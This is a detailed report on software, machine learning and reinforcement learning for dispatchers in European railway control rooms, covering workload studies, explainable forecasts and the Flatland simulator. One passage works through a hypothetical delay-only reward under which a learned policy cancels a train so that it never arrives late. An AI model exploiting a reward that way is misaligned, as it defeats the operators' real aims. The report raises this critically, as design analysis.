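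In a tool from ENYSE, another Spanish supplier, predictive algorithms find conflicts, a language model called Solver suggests solutions, and a second model called Critic challenges them. The software ranks the solutions by how little delay they cause and delivers them in less than a minute. A network controller must then validate the result. ENYSE designed the tool for depots and terminal stations and was still testing it there in May 2026.

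The Critic can catch a solution that sends two trains to the same platform. It is less likely to catch a mistake in the data that both models receive, such as a track closure that nobody recorded. The two models may also miss the same problems if they were trained on the same scenarios. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who know different things. The controller might learn more from the Critic's strongest remaining objection than from knowing that the proposal passed.

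### ÖBB's screen, step by step

The Austrian prototype shows the railway as a map. A dispatcher goes through five steps to change what the software is about to do.

1. A pin appears on the map where the software has detected a conflict.
2. The dispatcher selects the pin and sees the details of the conflict and a countdown to automatic resolution.
3. The dispatcher can step in by switching to manual mode, which pauses the automation.
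4. The software lists alternative solutions. As the dispatcher switches between them, markers on the map change to show the actions each would involve.
5. The dispatcher selects a solution and confirms it with another click.

With the countdown, ÖBB's dispatchers know that a decision is coming and how long they have to stop it. ARS had no countdown, so its signallers lacked this information.

The veto's usefulness depends on how long the countdown lasts and how many countdowns run at once. If five pins appear together, each with a one-minute countdown, a dispatcher who needs 30 seconds to understand a conflict can examine two before the software resolves the other three. Pausing the software helps, but the trains keep moving. A train at 120 km/h covers two kilometres a minute, so some alternatives will stop being possible while the dispatcher compares them. Pausing all conflicts leaves the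 dispatcher responsible for every one on the map, while pausing only one lets the others change as the dispatcher reads.

Select-and-confirm protects against a slip of the mouse but does little against poor judgement, because a dispatcher who has chosen the wrong solution will usually confirm it too. It also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. The dispatcher can accept the software's choice by doing nothing, but has to switch to manual mode, compare solutions and click twice to choose another. In ADA-PMB's pilots, agreeing took more work than disagreeing, so a high acceptance rate in Austria would be even weaker evidence of good advice than the 70 percent in Frankfurt.

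#### How it finds a solution in ten seconds

The Software Competence Center Hagenberg, an Austrian research company, developed the algorithms. One of them, A*, searches for the best route through a network by trying the most promising ones first. Another, safe interval path planning, also accounts for time by treating each piece of track as a series of gaps between other trains. If other trains occupy a section from 10:05 to 10:08 and again from 10:15, a train that needs four minutes to pass through can enter between 10:08 and 10:11. The algorithm only has to consider that gap, not every second of the hour.

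Planning trains one by one can give good paths to those planned first and leave the later ones stuck. Large neighbourhood search deals with this by removing some trains from a complete plan, replanning them and keeping the new plan if it is better. Repeating this many times tends to produce good plans quickly. Unlike the optimiser in ADA-PMB, large neighbourhood search does not calculate how far the plan could be from the best possible one.

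In simulation, the software solved conflicts involving up to 79 trains in under 10 seconds and always met its required response time of 120 seconds. Hacon, a Siemens company, reports that an optimiser in the same project takes at most 20 seconds to plan the next two hours of a heavily congested timetable. If a conflict leaves two minutes to respond and the software needs ten seconds, the railway could give the dispatcher most of the remaining 110 seconds.

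### When silence should count as consent

Whether a countdown is better than an approval button depends on what happens to the proposals that nobody has time to check. In an invented example, software proposes 100 solutions, 90 good and 10 bad. The dispatcher has time to check 40 of them, 36 good and 4 bad, and judges them all correctly.

| Rule | Good solutions carried out | Bad solutions carried out |
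|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher must approve | 36 | 0 |
| The software acts after a countdown | 90 | 6 |

The countdown adds 54 good solutions and 6 bad ones. It reduces total delay if a bad solution costs less than nine times what a good one saves. More generally, let *p* be the share of unchecked proposals that are good, *g* the delay a good one saves and *c* the delay a bad one adds. Acting without an answer is worthwhile when

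*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *c* / *g* < *p* / (1 − *p*)

When 90 percent of proposals are good, the limit is 9. If only 11 of 20 are good, as might happen in a major disruption, the limit falls to about 1.2. A countdown that works well for ordinary delays could then do harm on the worst days, when dispatchers let most countdowns run out. A railway could use a countdown for the types of conflict that the software has handled well and require approval for the rest.

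The calculation assumes that dispatchers check as many proposals under either rule. With a countdown, they can agree by doing nothing, so some will probably check fewer. The calculation also counts only delay, so it would be a poor guide to decisions that affect track workers or trains running on spoken authority.

### The case for passive supervision

ÖBB wants dispatchers to move from "active control to passive supervision" so they can manage larger and more complex networks. A good argument for this is that most conflicts are routine, and a plan that arrives in ten seconds can stop a delay from spreading before a person could finish reading about it. A dispatcher who isn't choosing between two late trains also has more time for the radio and for maintenance crews, where mistakes are more dangerous.

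Experience with ARS gives the idea some support, since Balfe's signallers often let the system run and still intervened. But correcting ARS's mistakes may have kept them in practice, and a router that needs correcting only once a week would not give dispatchers enough practice.

Giving each dispatcher a larger area is a separate risk. Suppose an area has 12 conflicts an hour and each takes three minutes to resolve by hand, which makes 36 minutes of work. If the dispatcher only has to check the software's solutions, at a minute each, the work falls to 12 minutes, and the railway could triple the area before it reached 36 minutes again. If the software then stopped working, the dispatcher would have to resolve 36 conflicts an hour by hand. That would take 108 minutes, which nobody could manage, however alert or well trained. The railway would have to keep extra dispatchers available, run fewer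 trains when the software fails, or accept a smaller saving in staff.

ÖBB's published results on computing time in simulated traffic show that the software can resolve conflicts fast enough for a dispatcher to supervise it. The results don't cover whether a dispatcher who has watched for two hours would notice the one solution that needs a veto. The developers could test that by planting a few bad solutions in a long simulator session and counting how many dispatchers veto them.

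### Full automation at a Paris terminus

The best numbers for letting software decide alone come from the French railway SNCF and Gustave Eiffel University. Their researchers linked an optimiser to OpenTrack, a detailed simulator of train movements. OpenTrack reports where the trains are, the optimiser forecasts the traffic and sends back new routes and orders, and the simulated trains follow them. The cycle repeats without anyone approving a plan.

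The optimiser cut average delay by 50 to 60 percent in two complicated areas. One was Saint-Lazare station in Paris, which has 27 platforms and around 100 trains an hour. The researchers simulated three hours of traffic there. The improvement remained large when they gave the optimiser inaccurate data. This matters because an optimiser that needs perfect data would be of little use in a control room.

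The researchers compared the optimiser with "applying the original plan", though, and a dispatcher would not have stuck to that plan. Suppose four trains are due at a junction at 10:00, 10:02, 10:04 and 10:06, and the first is running ten minutes late. If they keep their planned order, each is ten minutes late and the total delay is 40 minutes. Any dispatcher would let the other three go first, which cuts the total to 10 minutes, a reduction of 75 percent.

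Some of the improvement at Saint-Lazare must be what dispatchers would have achieved without the optimiser. If they would have cut the delay by 40 percent, to take an invented figure, and the optimiser cuts it by 55 percent, then 45 of every 100 minutes of delay remain instead of 60, a quarter less. That would still be a big gain for a busy station, but only an experiment with dispatchers could supply the real figure. Liebhold made that kind of comparison on a model railway in Aachen, with one dispatcher.

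### Trains that negotiate

*Self-organizing railway traffic management* (Naldini, Oddi and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the French simulations, proposes a more radical system. Software acting for each train negotiates with the software of nearby trains, and the control centre combines the results.

Every five minutes, each train identifies its neighbours, the trains that could need the same piece of track within the next 15 minutes. It then spends up to three minutes calculating a plan for itself and those neighbours. It keeps the best plan it found and the plan already in force, and sends both to its neighbours, which add them to their own lists. Two trains' choices are compatible if the trains never occupy the same section at the same time.

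Each train starts with the best-scoring plan on its list. If that plan clashes with its neighbours' choices, the train switches to the most compatible plan, or to the best-scoring of these if several are equally compatible. The trains repeat this until all neighbours agree or the process reaches its limit. The control centre then merges the agreed plans and keeps the old plan where trains failed to agree. An algorithm repairs any conflicts between trains too far apart to have been neighbours.

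One reason for doing this is that competing train companies may not want to reveal what a minute of delay costs them, since it would show how many passengers they carry. A central optimiser therefore has to count every minute of delay equally or use weights chosen by somebody else. In a negotiation, each company can apply its own costs without publishing them.

Naldini and colleagues tested the method on a 60 km line between Segrate and Ospitaletto in northern Italy, in 35 simulated scenarios with 93 trains each. It produced less delay than a leading central optimiser that also had three minutes per decision, and came close to the best achievable result. They attribute the advantage to how the method divides the problem, because each train searched only its own neighbourhood while the central optimiser had to search through all the trains in that time. A central system might get some of the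 same benefit by dividing its problem similarly.

The line's real timetable left so little room for improvement that the researchers compressed a full day of traffic into seven hours. The result therefore applies to a much busier railway than the existing one. They also assumed that every train would act to limit the others' delays as well as its own. Companies that cared only about their own trains might agree less often.

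The researchers call the method fully explainable because anyone can trace how the trains reached a decision, but the trace may not justify the decision. If an express and a freight train both plan to go first, the rule above means that whichever train reconsiders its plan first detects the conflict and gives way, even if waiting is worse for it than for the other train. In the simulation, chance determines which train that is. A dispatcher or regulator who asked why the express waited could get a complete answer and still find it unsatisfactory.

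No step in this process waits for a dispatcher. Someone who knows that a train has a faulty door would have to enter that information before the trains negotiate, because changing the train's path afterwards could undo its agreement with all the neighbouring trains.

### More work for Dutch controllers

*Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event* (2026), Europe's Rail's report on the Borlänge event, describes tools that significantly reduce dispatchers' workload. The partnership's *Newsletter #4* (2026) adds that poor decision support and mismatched procedures can increase workload. Two of the demonstrations measured dispatchers' workload in a simulator and got opposite results.

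ProRail, which runs the Dutch rail network, studied what happens in the control room when trains drive themselves between stations while a driver supervises (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026, *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*). Each of the seven teams had a train driver, two traffic controllers and a network controller. Traffic controllers set routes and talk to drivers, and network controllers replan or cancel trains over a wider area, so they share what this report calls the dispatcher's work. The project's poster gives 28 operators, but two were ill, so 26 took part.

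Each team worked four sessions on the line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, which passes Schiphol Airport. In the delay scenario, trains ran 6, 7 or 10 minutes late. In the disruption scenario, a police incident at Schiphol and a switch failure at Diemen Zuid followed ten quiet minutes. The teams did both scenarios with conventional trains in the morning and repeated them with automatic trains after lunch. After each session they rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

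| Role and scenario | Conventional trains | Automatic trains | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers, delay | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Network controllers, delay | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Traffic controllers, disruption | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Network controllers, disruption | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The rise was statistically significant for the delay scenario and for the two scenarios combined, but not for the disruption scenario alone. Some ratings are missing. In the delay scenario, for example, all 13 traffic controllers rated the session with conventional trains, but only nine rated the one with automatic trains.

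Doing the automatic sessions last probably made the rise look smaller, because the controllers had already seen the same delays in the morning and agreed that this made the afternoon easier. Tiredness could have made the rise look larger. The rise was largest in the first session with automatic trains, so some of it may have come from learning a new way of working. Unfamiliar screens are a less likely cause, since controllers said they got used to them quickly.

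The controllers blamed the procedures. When a Dutch passenger train runs late, a traffic controller normally changes when the system sets the train's route but not the planned times. An automatic train follows the planned times, so someone has to correct them. That task moved to the network controllers, who do not normally do it, and they and the traffic controllers had to talk to each other more. The automatic trains also used times in seconds, while the plan gave them in minutes.

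The traffic management system neither detected conflicts nor suggested solutions, so the study is poor evidence against tools like ÖBB's or Mermec's. It shows what can happen when a railway automates the trains and leaves controllers to adapt. ARS made disruption harder for signallers by adding work with the software, but it reduced their work overall. These controllers, by contrast, had more to do even when a few trains were simply late.

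Trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale over the day. That could be a sensible reaction to an unfinished system, but nobody measured the system's reliability, so it is unclear whether trust became better calibrated. Technical faults interrupted some sessions, so the researchers left out all data on how well the trains ran. The controllers saw benefits, such as more accurate arrival times, but did not consider the arrangement acceptable for daily use (Aoun, Sehic and colleagues, 2026, *Best practices report from mainline capacity assessment*).

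A separate technical demonstration in the same simulator included some of the missing support. Its software detects where two automatic trains would get too close and adjusts their target times so that one slows down early. It alerts the controller only if speed changes cannot solve the conflict. In one case near Schiphol, the software reported a conflict it could not solve, and moving one train to another platform track removed it. The trains still arrived 322 and 197 seconds late. Aoun and colleagues describe this as a technical test, so it does not show whether the software would have made the job easier for the controllers in the workload study.

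### Less work for four Swedish dispatchers

Trafikverket and VTI, the Swedish road and transport research institute, tested a decision support tool for what they call order management when infrastructure fails. This appears to mean preparing the orders drivers need to proceed, since the developers next want to build an interface for drivers. Four dispatchers each worked through two simulated two-hour scenarios, one with the tool and one without. Some scenarios had a major disruption, others a minor one.

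The dispatchers rated their workload on the nine-point Integrated Workload Scale, experts assessed their performance, and the researchers asked the dispatchers how acceptable they found the tool. According to FP1 MOTIONAL, workload in order management fell, performance improved and usability was very high. The researchers also recorded heart rates, which can rise with mental effort, but could not use the data because the monitor gave unrealistic readings. The workload result therefore comes from the dispatchers' own ratings, and they knew when they had the new tool.

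Four dispatchers is a very small sample. If the tool made no difference and each dispatcher were equally likely to report more or less work, all four would report less about one time in 16. The eight sessions also covered two sizes of disruption, each with and without the tool, so each combination had an average of two sessions. The two-hour scenarios are a strength because they allow more time for work to build up than the 15-minute platform closure in Balfe's experiment.

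### Why the results differ

The Swedish tool made it easier for dispatchers to manage orders, a job they already had. The Dutch system gave controllers a new job, correcting planned times for automatic trains, but no tool for doing it. If this explanation is right, automation reduces the dispatcher's workload when it completes a task, and increases it when it requires the dispatcher to supply something the railway used to manage without, such as an exact plan.

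The explanation also fits ADA-PMB, where each recommendation needed a telephone call. But the Dutch and Swedish studies differed in almost everything else, including the task, traffic, scale and how finished the software was. ProRail could test the explanation directly by repeating its delay scenario with automatic trains. It would give half the teams a tool that detects and resolves conflicts, and vary the order of the sessions between teams. It would also have to decide who corrects the planned times. Dressler and colleagues suggest either adapting the software to the existing Dutch roles or changing the roles to fit the software's European design. If ProRail changed the roles and added the tool at the same time, it would not know which change had reduced the work.

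## Machine-learning predictions with explanations: Infrabel and a prototype for Italian control rooms

ProRail's controllers rated their workload after each session, when it was too late to help them. Infrabel, which runs Belgium's rail network, has built a tool that forecasts how busy each traffic controller will be in the next 15 minutes and shows a supervisor which factors led to the forecast. Researchers at the University of Konstanz built a prototype for Italian control rooms that shows dispatchers what is likely to happen if train A or train B goes first. Both projects try to make machine learning understandable to staff.

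### What Infrabel counts as work

Infrabel's control rooms log every action staff take, more than five million tasks a month. In *Explainable predictions for real-time employee workload management in railway control rooms*, Sobrie, Verschelde and Roets (2023) used the log for February 2022 to measure how much of each of six kinds of work the traffic controller did at every workstation in every 15-minute interval.

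The model forecasts each kind of work from inputs that include the trains in the area, their delays, the controller's current tasks, experience and training, and the use of automatic route setting. It also uses information about the controller's partner, a colleague working alongside them.

The forecast has two stages because the reason a task arises may differ from the reason it takes long. For example, a signal failure may determine whether a controller has to telephone drivers, while the number of stopped trains determines how long the calls last. The first stage predicts from the past hour which kinds of work will occur in each quarter of the next hour. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that processes events in sequence. The second stage estimates how many seconds each predicted kind of work will take. It uses XGBoost, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting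 the errors of those before it. The forecast skips the first stage for opening signals because controllers do that in almost every quarter-hour.

| Work | Intervals with none | AUC, first stage | Error, second stage | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening signals for trains | 0.7% | – | 18 seconds | 0.73 |
| Changing tracks and platforms to reduce delay | 40.7% | 0.73 | 44 seconds | 0.42 |
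| Changing automatic route setting | 16.3% | 0.84 | 19 seconds | 0.56 |
| Safety interventions | 78.2% | 0.82 | 9 seconds | 0.41 |
| Telephone calls with drivers | 60.6% | 0.78 | 66 seconds | 0.42 |
| Explaining the causes of delays | 48.7% | 0.71 | 56 seconds | 0.28 |

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random interval with that kind of work than to a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The error is the root mean square error, which weights large misses more heavily. The rank correlation measures how well the forecasts order intervals from least work to most.

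The model is best at forecasting the opening of signals, which largely follows the timetable. It is much weaker on telephone calls and track changes, which increase when something goes wrong and a supervisor most needs a warning. The error for safety work is small, perhaps only because the work is usually brief. The 2023 paper also doesn't compare the model with a simple rule, such as assuming that the next 15 minutes will be like the last 15, so it is hard to tell how much machine learning adds. Sobrie, Verschelde and Roets (2024) compared many learned models in a later version, *Explainable real-time predictive analytics on employee workload in digital railway control rooms*, and found that LightGBM, another method based on decision trees, performed best.

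Even a perfect forecast of logged tasks would leave out some of the work, because a controller may spend two minutes working out which train should wait and produce a single log entry. Comparing system data with other measures can help show how much this matters. *Comparison of real-time relative workload measurements in rail signallers* (van Broekhoven, 2016) compared such data with signallers' ratings on the Integrated Workload Scale and the electrical activity of their skin.

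### How SHAP divides up a forecast

Feature attribution divides a model's forecast among its inputs. Infrabel's tool uses SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which come from game theory and were designed to share out the proceeds of cooperation. SHAP starts from a baseline, usually the model's average forecast, and gives each factor a positive or negative contribution:

forecast = baseline + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₙ

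where *φ*ᵢ is the contribution of factor *i*. The difficulty is that a factor's effect can depend on which others the calculation has already included.

In an invented example, the baseline forecast is 200 seconds of work in the next 15 minutes. At one workstation, several trains are late and the controller's partner is busy. The delays alone raise the forecast to 260 seconds, and the busy partner alone raises it to 220. Together they raise it to 320, because late trains cause more work when the partner can't help. SHAP adds the factors in every possible order and averages each factor's effect on the forecast.

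| Order | Contribution of delays | Contribution of busy partner |
|---|---|---|
| Delays first | 260 − 200 = 60 | 320 − 260 = 60 |
| Partner first | 320 − 220 = 100 | 220 − 200 = 20 |
| Average | 80 | 40 |

If automatic route setting lowers the forecast by 50 seconds regardless of the order in which the factors are considered, the result is 200 + 80 + 40 − 50 = 270 seconds. The supervisor sees this forecast and the three contributions that make it differ from the average of 200 seconds.

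These contributions show how the model calculated its forecast, and they can mislead anyone who takes them for causes. In Infrabel's data, the use of automation was the most important factor in forecasting total workload. Sobrie and colleagues explain that controllers automate route setting when traffic is simple and they already have little to do, so the −50 in the example may partly reflect a quiet period. If a supervisor told a controller to switch on automation during a disruption to save 50 seconds, it might not save any time.

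### What the supervisor can do with the forecast

The tool has two views. One is a plan of the control room that marks workstations with too much or too little work ahead, and the other breaks down the forecast for a single workstation. The supervisor chooses the remedy, which might be sending help, postponing a break or moving some trains to a neighbour's area. The breakdown could help with that choice. If delays account for most of the forecast, the extra work may last as long as the delays do. If the main factor is a busy partner, that partner may need help first.

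The tool also has to set a threshold between normal and excessive workload, and if that threshold is wrong, even a forecast accurate to the second can lead to a wrong warning. *Workload Dynamics in Safety-Critical Monitoring Roles* (2025), which models workload and human error using data from Belgian traffic controllers, describes finding the best level of mental workload as a formidable challenge.

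Sobrie and Verschelde also interviewed users for a companion paper in 2024. According to Mancuso and colleagues, the interviews covered fairness, reliability and transparency, and how explanations affected trust and understanding. The system in that paper offered personalised explanations and let users compare themselves with their peers. A dissertation on the Infrabel research, *Explainable predictive analytics and decision support for real-time control room management* (2024), reports that users mostly viewed the proof of concept positively, but that it needed further validation and refinement. Users can like an explanation without getting better at spotting bad forecasts, so interviews alone can't show whether their trust is well calibrated.

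### Why Italian dispatchers ignored the software's choice

The Italian prototype began with visits to RFI's control centres in Milan, Florence and Genoa. *Visual Analytics of Railway Data and Models* (2018), a report from IN2DREAMS, the EU-funded project behind the prototype, describes the dispatchers' existing screens, which include a planning graph with yellow crosses marking conflicts. A rule-based system may already have selected the train that should go first, but it doesn't explain why or show how the choice would affect other trains.

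In *Visual Analytics for Supporting Conflict Resolution in Large Railway Networks*, Schlegel, Jentner and colleagues report that most dispatchers did not use these suggestions. They relied on experience because the same trains often came into conflict at the same time each day. Newcomers and dispatchers who had moved to another region lacked that experience, so they most needed advice but were also least able to judge it. Dispatchers were also hesitant about the more accurate machine-learning models, which recommended one option without showing why the other was worse.

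They had reason to distrust the forecasts as well. Dispatchers told the researchers that they usually waited until a conflict was no more than 20 minutes away, because conflicts forecast further ahead might disappear when the forecast changed. One of RFI's models can produce such errors because it subtracts a fixed amount of time from a train's delay for each section of line, whatever the weather, congestion or time of day. If a train is ten minutes late and the next three sections have recovery times of one, two and one minutes, the model forecasts a delay of six minutes. On a crowded evening the train may still arrive ten minutes late, so the forecast conflict may never happen or may involve a different train.

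An explanation could have shown dispatchers when to doubt that forecast, but it would not have corrected it. DB InfraGO rejected pure machine learning partly because train companies could demand reasons for a decision. The Konstanz researchers kept machine learning and tried to make its predictions understandable to dispatchers.

### Train A or train B

The prototype uses a hybrid model. A decision tree based on dispatchers' experience first sorts the case by features such as the section of line, train type, weekday and time of day. It then selects a random forest, a large group of decision trees trained on past traffic, to make the forecast. When two trains conflict, a window opens with five elements:

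- The decision tree, with the path that led to the chosen forest and the three inputs that matter most to that forest.
- Bar charts comparing the forecast results for A and B, such as running time and cost.
- Lines linking each measure to the train that does better on it.
- Two planning graphs side by side, one with A going first and the other with B, where red shading marks departures from the timetable.
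- A history of similar conflicts, with the model's recommendation and the dispatcher's choice.

Side-by-side forecasts are a feature that ADA-PMB's cards lacked. A dispatcher can see that sending train A first would cause less total delay and still send B first, because the graph shows that A would hold up a train with an important connection.

Which of the two options is better can also depend on whether the dispatcher compares delays or penalties. In an example from IN2DREAMS, train A has the longer delay, but delaying train B costs RFI more in penalties. A dispatcher who looked only at delay would send A first. With both figures, stopping A seems more reasonable, because A loses only a few more minutes and B may recover some of its more expensive delay.

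The penalty forecast is less certain than it appears, because the final amount depends on how much of the delay was RFI's fault. RFI and the train company may not settle that until months later, sometimes after a legal dispute. Beside each graph, the prototype also summarizes cost and delay with one to five icons each. If each icon stood for €100, forecasts of €199 and €201 would differ by an icon, while €201 and €299 would look the same. The bar charts allow a finer comparison, but neither display removes the uncertainty about fault.

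Dispatchers who disagree with the model can choose another branch of the decision tree, which switches to a different forest. This lets them correct a poor choice of model, such as one that ignores the rush hour, but it also lets them try branches until one supports the train they already preferred. Schlegel and colleagues name confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as a risk when dispatchers decide from experience. The branch selection in their own design could worsen this bias by making a hunch look like a forecast.

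The researchers evaluated the prototype with a worked example. In the first version, the model ranks option B above option A because B has a lower penalty cost, and an imagined dispatcher checks the reasons and agrees. In the second, the dispatcher rejects the model's inputs, selects another branch and finds that A now looks better. Neither version includes what the trains did afterwards. RFI staff reviewed the displays during development and agreed that train lines had become easier to follow. Their feedback improved the design, but it doesn't show that dispatchers would make better decisions with the prototype.

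Cakmak, Castiglia and colleagues, in *Visualization For Train Management*, describe the ideal user as a "stateless operator", who can decide from what is on the screen without remembering earlier cases. Such an operator can take over a complex situation within seconds, which would help a dispatcher returning from a break. But Bainbridge's plant operators needed time to get a feel for the process, and much of what the Boston dispatchers knew was not in any computer. A dispatcher who relies only on the screen also has no other information for checking whether it is right.

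### Which explanation exposes a wrong prediction?

Suppose the prototype recommends sending train A first because it predicts that train B will leave its platform at 10:12. The dispatcher has just heard by phone that B has a faulty door and cannot leave before 10:20. The dispatcher can see the mistake on the side-by-side graphs, where B's line leaves the station at 10:12, but would have to infer it from an attribution that put "normal stopping time" at the top.

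Suppose the weather data still show yesterday's storm, so the model adds three minutes to A's journey. On the graph, A looks like any other train that is slightly late. A dispatcher who saw the attribution "heavy rain: +3 minutes" on a dry morning would spot the error at once.

Unlike SHAP values, which apply to a single forecast, the prototype's list of three inputs is the same for every forecast from a given forest. It ranks the inputs by how often the forest uses them to split past cases. "Weather" at the top means that weather is generally useful for prediction, not necessarily that it delayed a particular train.

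Dispatchers can therefore spot a wrong input more easily from attribution and a wrong result from a display of consequences. Neither can reveal an unrecorded track closure, but the graphs show where the trains are supposed to go, so a dispatcher who knows about the closure can spot the mistake.

For a dispatcher with a few minutes to choose between two trains, seeing the consequences of each option is probably more useful than attribution. The consequences are given in the times and places the dispatcher already works with, and the forecast for the chosen option can later be compared with what happened. Attribution suits people with more time, such as a supervisor planning the next hour or a developer looking for faulty data. The University of Konstanz's *IN2DREAMS* project page says the improvements should not require operators to retrain, which is more plausible for two planning graphs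 than for a decision tree linked to a random forest.

The history view could help dispatchers judge how much to trust the model if it compares past forecasts with actual delays. Schlegel and colleagues also suggest that frequent agreement between dispatchers and the model could strengthen trust, while frequent disagreement could indicate a poor model. Agreement, like ADA-PMB's acceptance rate, is weak evidence that the advice is good. British signallers who said they understood ARS also tended to trust it more, but that did not show their trust was deserved.

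### When a workload forecast becomes surveillance

Infrabel's researchers present their tool as a way to protect staff. They argue that if managers can foresee when staff will have too much or too little work, they can prevent it. However, the tool relies on a detailed record of what each person does, and its output goes to that person's supervisor. According to EURNEX's *On Track Lab*, a profile of the research centre that Infrabel founded with two universities, the centre's mission is to "empower control room managers".

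The dissertation addresses privacy by stating that the researchers anonymised the data. This protects staff in the research, but not in a working control room, where one traffic controller is responsible for each zone and the supervisor can see who is sitting there. The model also uses experience and training as inputs, so an explanation might show that a controller's inexperience adds 30 seconds to the forecast. The supervisor could then offer help or mark the controller down.

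Comparing controllers with their colleagues carries the same risk. A controller might learn from seeing that others at the same workstation use automation more, but if a manager used the comparison to rank staff, a controller with more disrupted shifts could look slow. Attribution offers some protection because it can show that delays account for the extra work, but only if the manager checks the breakdown as well as the total.

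Forecasts of low workload could also affect jobs. When a workstation is underloaded, a supervisor can give its controller more varied work, but the railway can also merge it with a neighbouring one. The log records actions better than thought, so a controller who watches carefully and rarely intervenes might look underused. Staff who expected to be judged by the log would have a reason to create extra entries, which would make the forecasts less accurate.

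A railway could reduce these risks by showing controllers their own forecasts, letting them challenge the explanations, and deleting individual forecasts after the shift. It could also agree with staff that managers may not use the data for appraisal or discipline. The Italian history view needs similar limits because it records each time a dispatcher overrules the model. Dispatchers who expect to have to justify every disagreement may start accepting advice they believe is wrong.

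## AI4REALNET: reinforcement learning and mutual learning between dispatcher and AI

AI4REALNET is a European research project that aims to have software learn from the times when dispatchers overrule it, and dispatchers learn from the software. Its partners include the Swiss railway SBB, Germany's Deutsche Bahn, universities, software companies, and operators of power grids and air traffic control. The project plans to validate its methods in six use cases across rail, power grids and air traffic control, according to CORDIS's *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*.

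*AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes AI4REALNET's six use cases, two of which concern railways. In one, software reschedules trains by itself while a person monitors it. In the other, an assistant recommends options to a dispatcher. SBB's plan to raise its network's capacity by 30 percent by 2040 gives it a practical reason to be interested.

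### Trains as agents in Flatland

Much of the project's railway work uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Mistakes on a real railway could block trains, so the researchers use Flatland, an open-source simulator that represents a railway as a grid of square cells. In *Flatland-RL*, Mohanty, Nygren and Laurent (2020) presented it as a deliberately simplified railway for fast experiments and used it for a public competition.

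In reinforcement learning, an agent is a decision-maker. Each train in Flatland is an agent that receives an observation and chooses an action at every time step. *The FLATLAND Framework* (Schneider, 2025) lists three forms of observation: a view of the whole grid, a view of the cells near the train, and a tree that branches along the tracks ahead. The train can carry on as before, stop, go forward, turn left or turn right. Some trains break down at random and block the track for a while.

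After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that rates the result. Training looks for a policy, a rule for turning observations into actions, that makes the expected total as large as possible:

maximise E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₕ]

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *h* is the last step. Because the total counts, a policy can learn to stop a train now to avoid a jam later. It has to do so with incomplete information. A train can forecast where the others will be, but they are choosing actions too, so the forecast may be wrong.

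### A reward that counts only delay

The developers choose the reward, and an obvious choice can work very badly. In a hypothetical example, an express running four minutes late and the last local train of the evening need the same single track. The reward subtracts one point for each minute of delay on arrival.

| Choice | Express | Local train | Delay only | Delay, plus 30 points for a cancellation |
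|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express first | 4 minutes late | 7 minutes late | −11 | −11 |
| Local train first | 9 minutes late | On time | −9 | −9 |
| Local train never leaves | 4 minutes late | Cancelled | −4 | −34 |

With the first reward, the best policy is to keep the local train at its platform all night, because a train that never leaves can't arrive late. Any dispatcher would refuse that advice. In this case, a cancellation penalty of more than five points corrects the problem, and the policy then sends the local train first.

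The penalty creates its own problem if it is the same for every train. In a bad disruption, running the local train might add 35 minutes of delay to other trains, and the policy would cancel it again. A dispatcher might accept that for a train that runs every ten minutes, but not for the last train home. The developers could add a higher penalty for last trains, but they would then also have to think of connections, school trains and whatever else dispatchers consider without being asked.

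ADA-PMB's formula can leave things out too. But if DB InfraGO changes a priority weight, the optimiser can use the new weight in its next plan, whereas a learned policy still reflects the old reward until someone retrains it.

### Learning when to let a train leave

A single policy also gets little practice at some decisions, such as when a train should depart. A train departs onto the Flatland map by choosing "forward", the same action that later moves it along the track. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 15 percent of forward actions were departures. These decisions matter because one train too many on the map can block the others.

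The Maze-Flatland method therefore trains two policies. The first, called "dispatching", covers only the moment of departure, which is a small part of a dispatcher's job.

| | Departure policy | Routing policy |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before the train enters the map | At switches, once the train is running |
| What it observes | How full the map is, the time left, and where the train's two shortest paths overlap with those of running trains | The planned and alternative paths ahead, and the observation of the first train it would meet on them |
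| What it can choose | Leave or wait | Follow the planned path, take another or stop |

Besides learning by trial and error, the policies learn to imitate the results of a search program that tries out sequences of actions in the simulator. The researchers discarded the examples from trains that failed to reach their destination before the policies learned from them. They trained the routing policy until more than half the trains arrived in a test with 15 trains, then left it unchanged while they trained the departure policy. The departure policy began by copying a simple rule that a train should wait if there is an immediate conflict on its likely paths.

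Castagna and colleagues ran 50 simulations at each of five difficulty levels, with 7, 10, 20, 50 and 80 trains. They compared Maze-Flatland with an earlier learned policy, two simple rule-based methods and prioritised planning, which the winners of the 2020 Flatland competition had used. Prioritised planning finds paths for trains one at a time, so that each train avoids those already planned.

With 7 or 10 trains, prioritised planning got the most trains to their destinations. Maze-Flatland did best in heavier traffic, and with 80 trains it got about half to their destinations. On average, no more than four trains ended in deadlock, where trains block each other and none can move. Deadlock also matters in a real control room, because an interlocking prevents collisions but not deadlocks.

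About 40 of the 80 trains arrived, up to four were stuck, and the other 36 or so had not departed or had not finished. Castagna and colleagues explain that the departure policy held trains back until too little time remained before the simulation ended. A real railway has no such cut-off, so many of those trains would have run very late instead. Delay among the trains that arrived also grew with traffic. The researchers had put arrivals and avoiding deadlock ahead of punctuality, the reverse of the delay-only reward, whereas a dispatcher would want trains both to arrive without deadlock and to be on time.

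The comparison with planning also depends on train speeds. All the trains moved at one cell per step, so at the peak about 64 of the 80 competed for track at once. With mixed speeds the peak would have been about 46. The competition winners' method and the earlier learned policy were built for mixed speeds, and both did worse here than in their original tests. The result is good evidence that separating departures from routing helps when a simple network is crowded, but it only weakly supports the claim that learning beats planning on a main line, where an express catches up with a freight train. The comparison also did not include an optimiser like ADA-PMB's.

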